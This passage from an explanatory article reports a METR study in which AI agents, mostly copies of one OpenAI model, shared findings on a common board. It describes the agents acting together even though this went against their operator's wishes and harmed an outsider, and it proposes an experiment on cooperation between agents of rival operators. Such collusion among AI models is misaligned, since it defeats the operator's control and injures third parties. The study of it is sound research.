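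Every agent on the board could read the others' findings, whether or not it contributed any. An agent could therefore have used the shared discoveries while spending all its effort on its own task. METR noticed no free-riding of this kind, although it would probably have benefited the agent doing it. This suggests that something other than self-interest sustained the collaboration.

Training is one plausible explanation. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model. According to an OpenAI report quoted by CyberScoop, the company trained that model for persistence and "multiagent collaboration", among other things. METR did not investigate whether this training caused the behaviour. It also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warns that their summaries may have been too charitable.

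The incident shows that agents can act together even when doing so sets them back somewhat, goes against their operator's wishes and harms an outsider. It doesn't show that agents with separate operators would cooperate without coordination, because all of these agents worked for OpenAI and had a channel for making plans. An experiment closer to the purchasing agents' situation would assign half of the agents to a competing operator, tell every agent which side each of the others was on, and test whether any still ended their own runs to help the other side.
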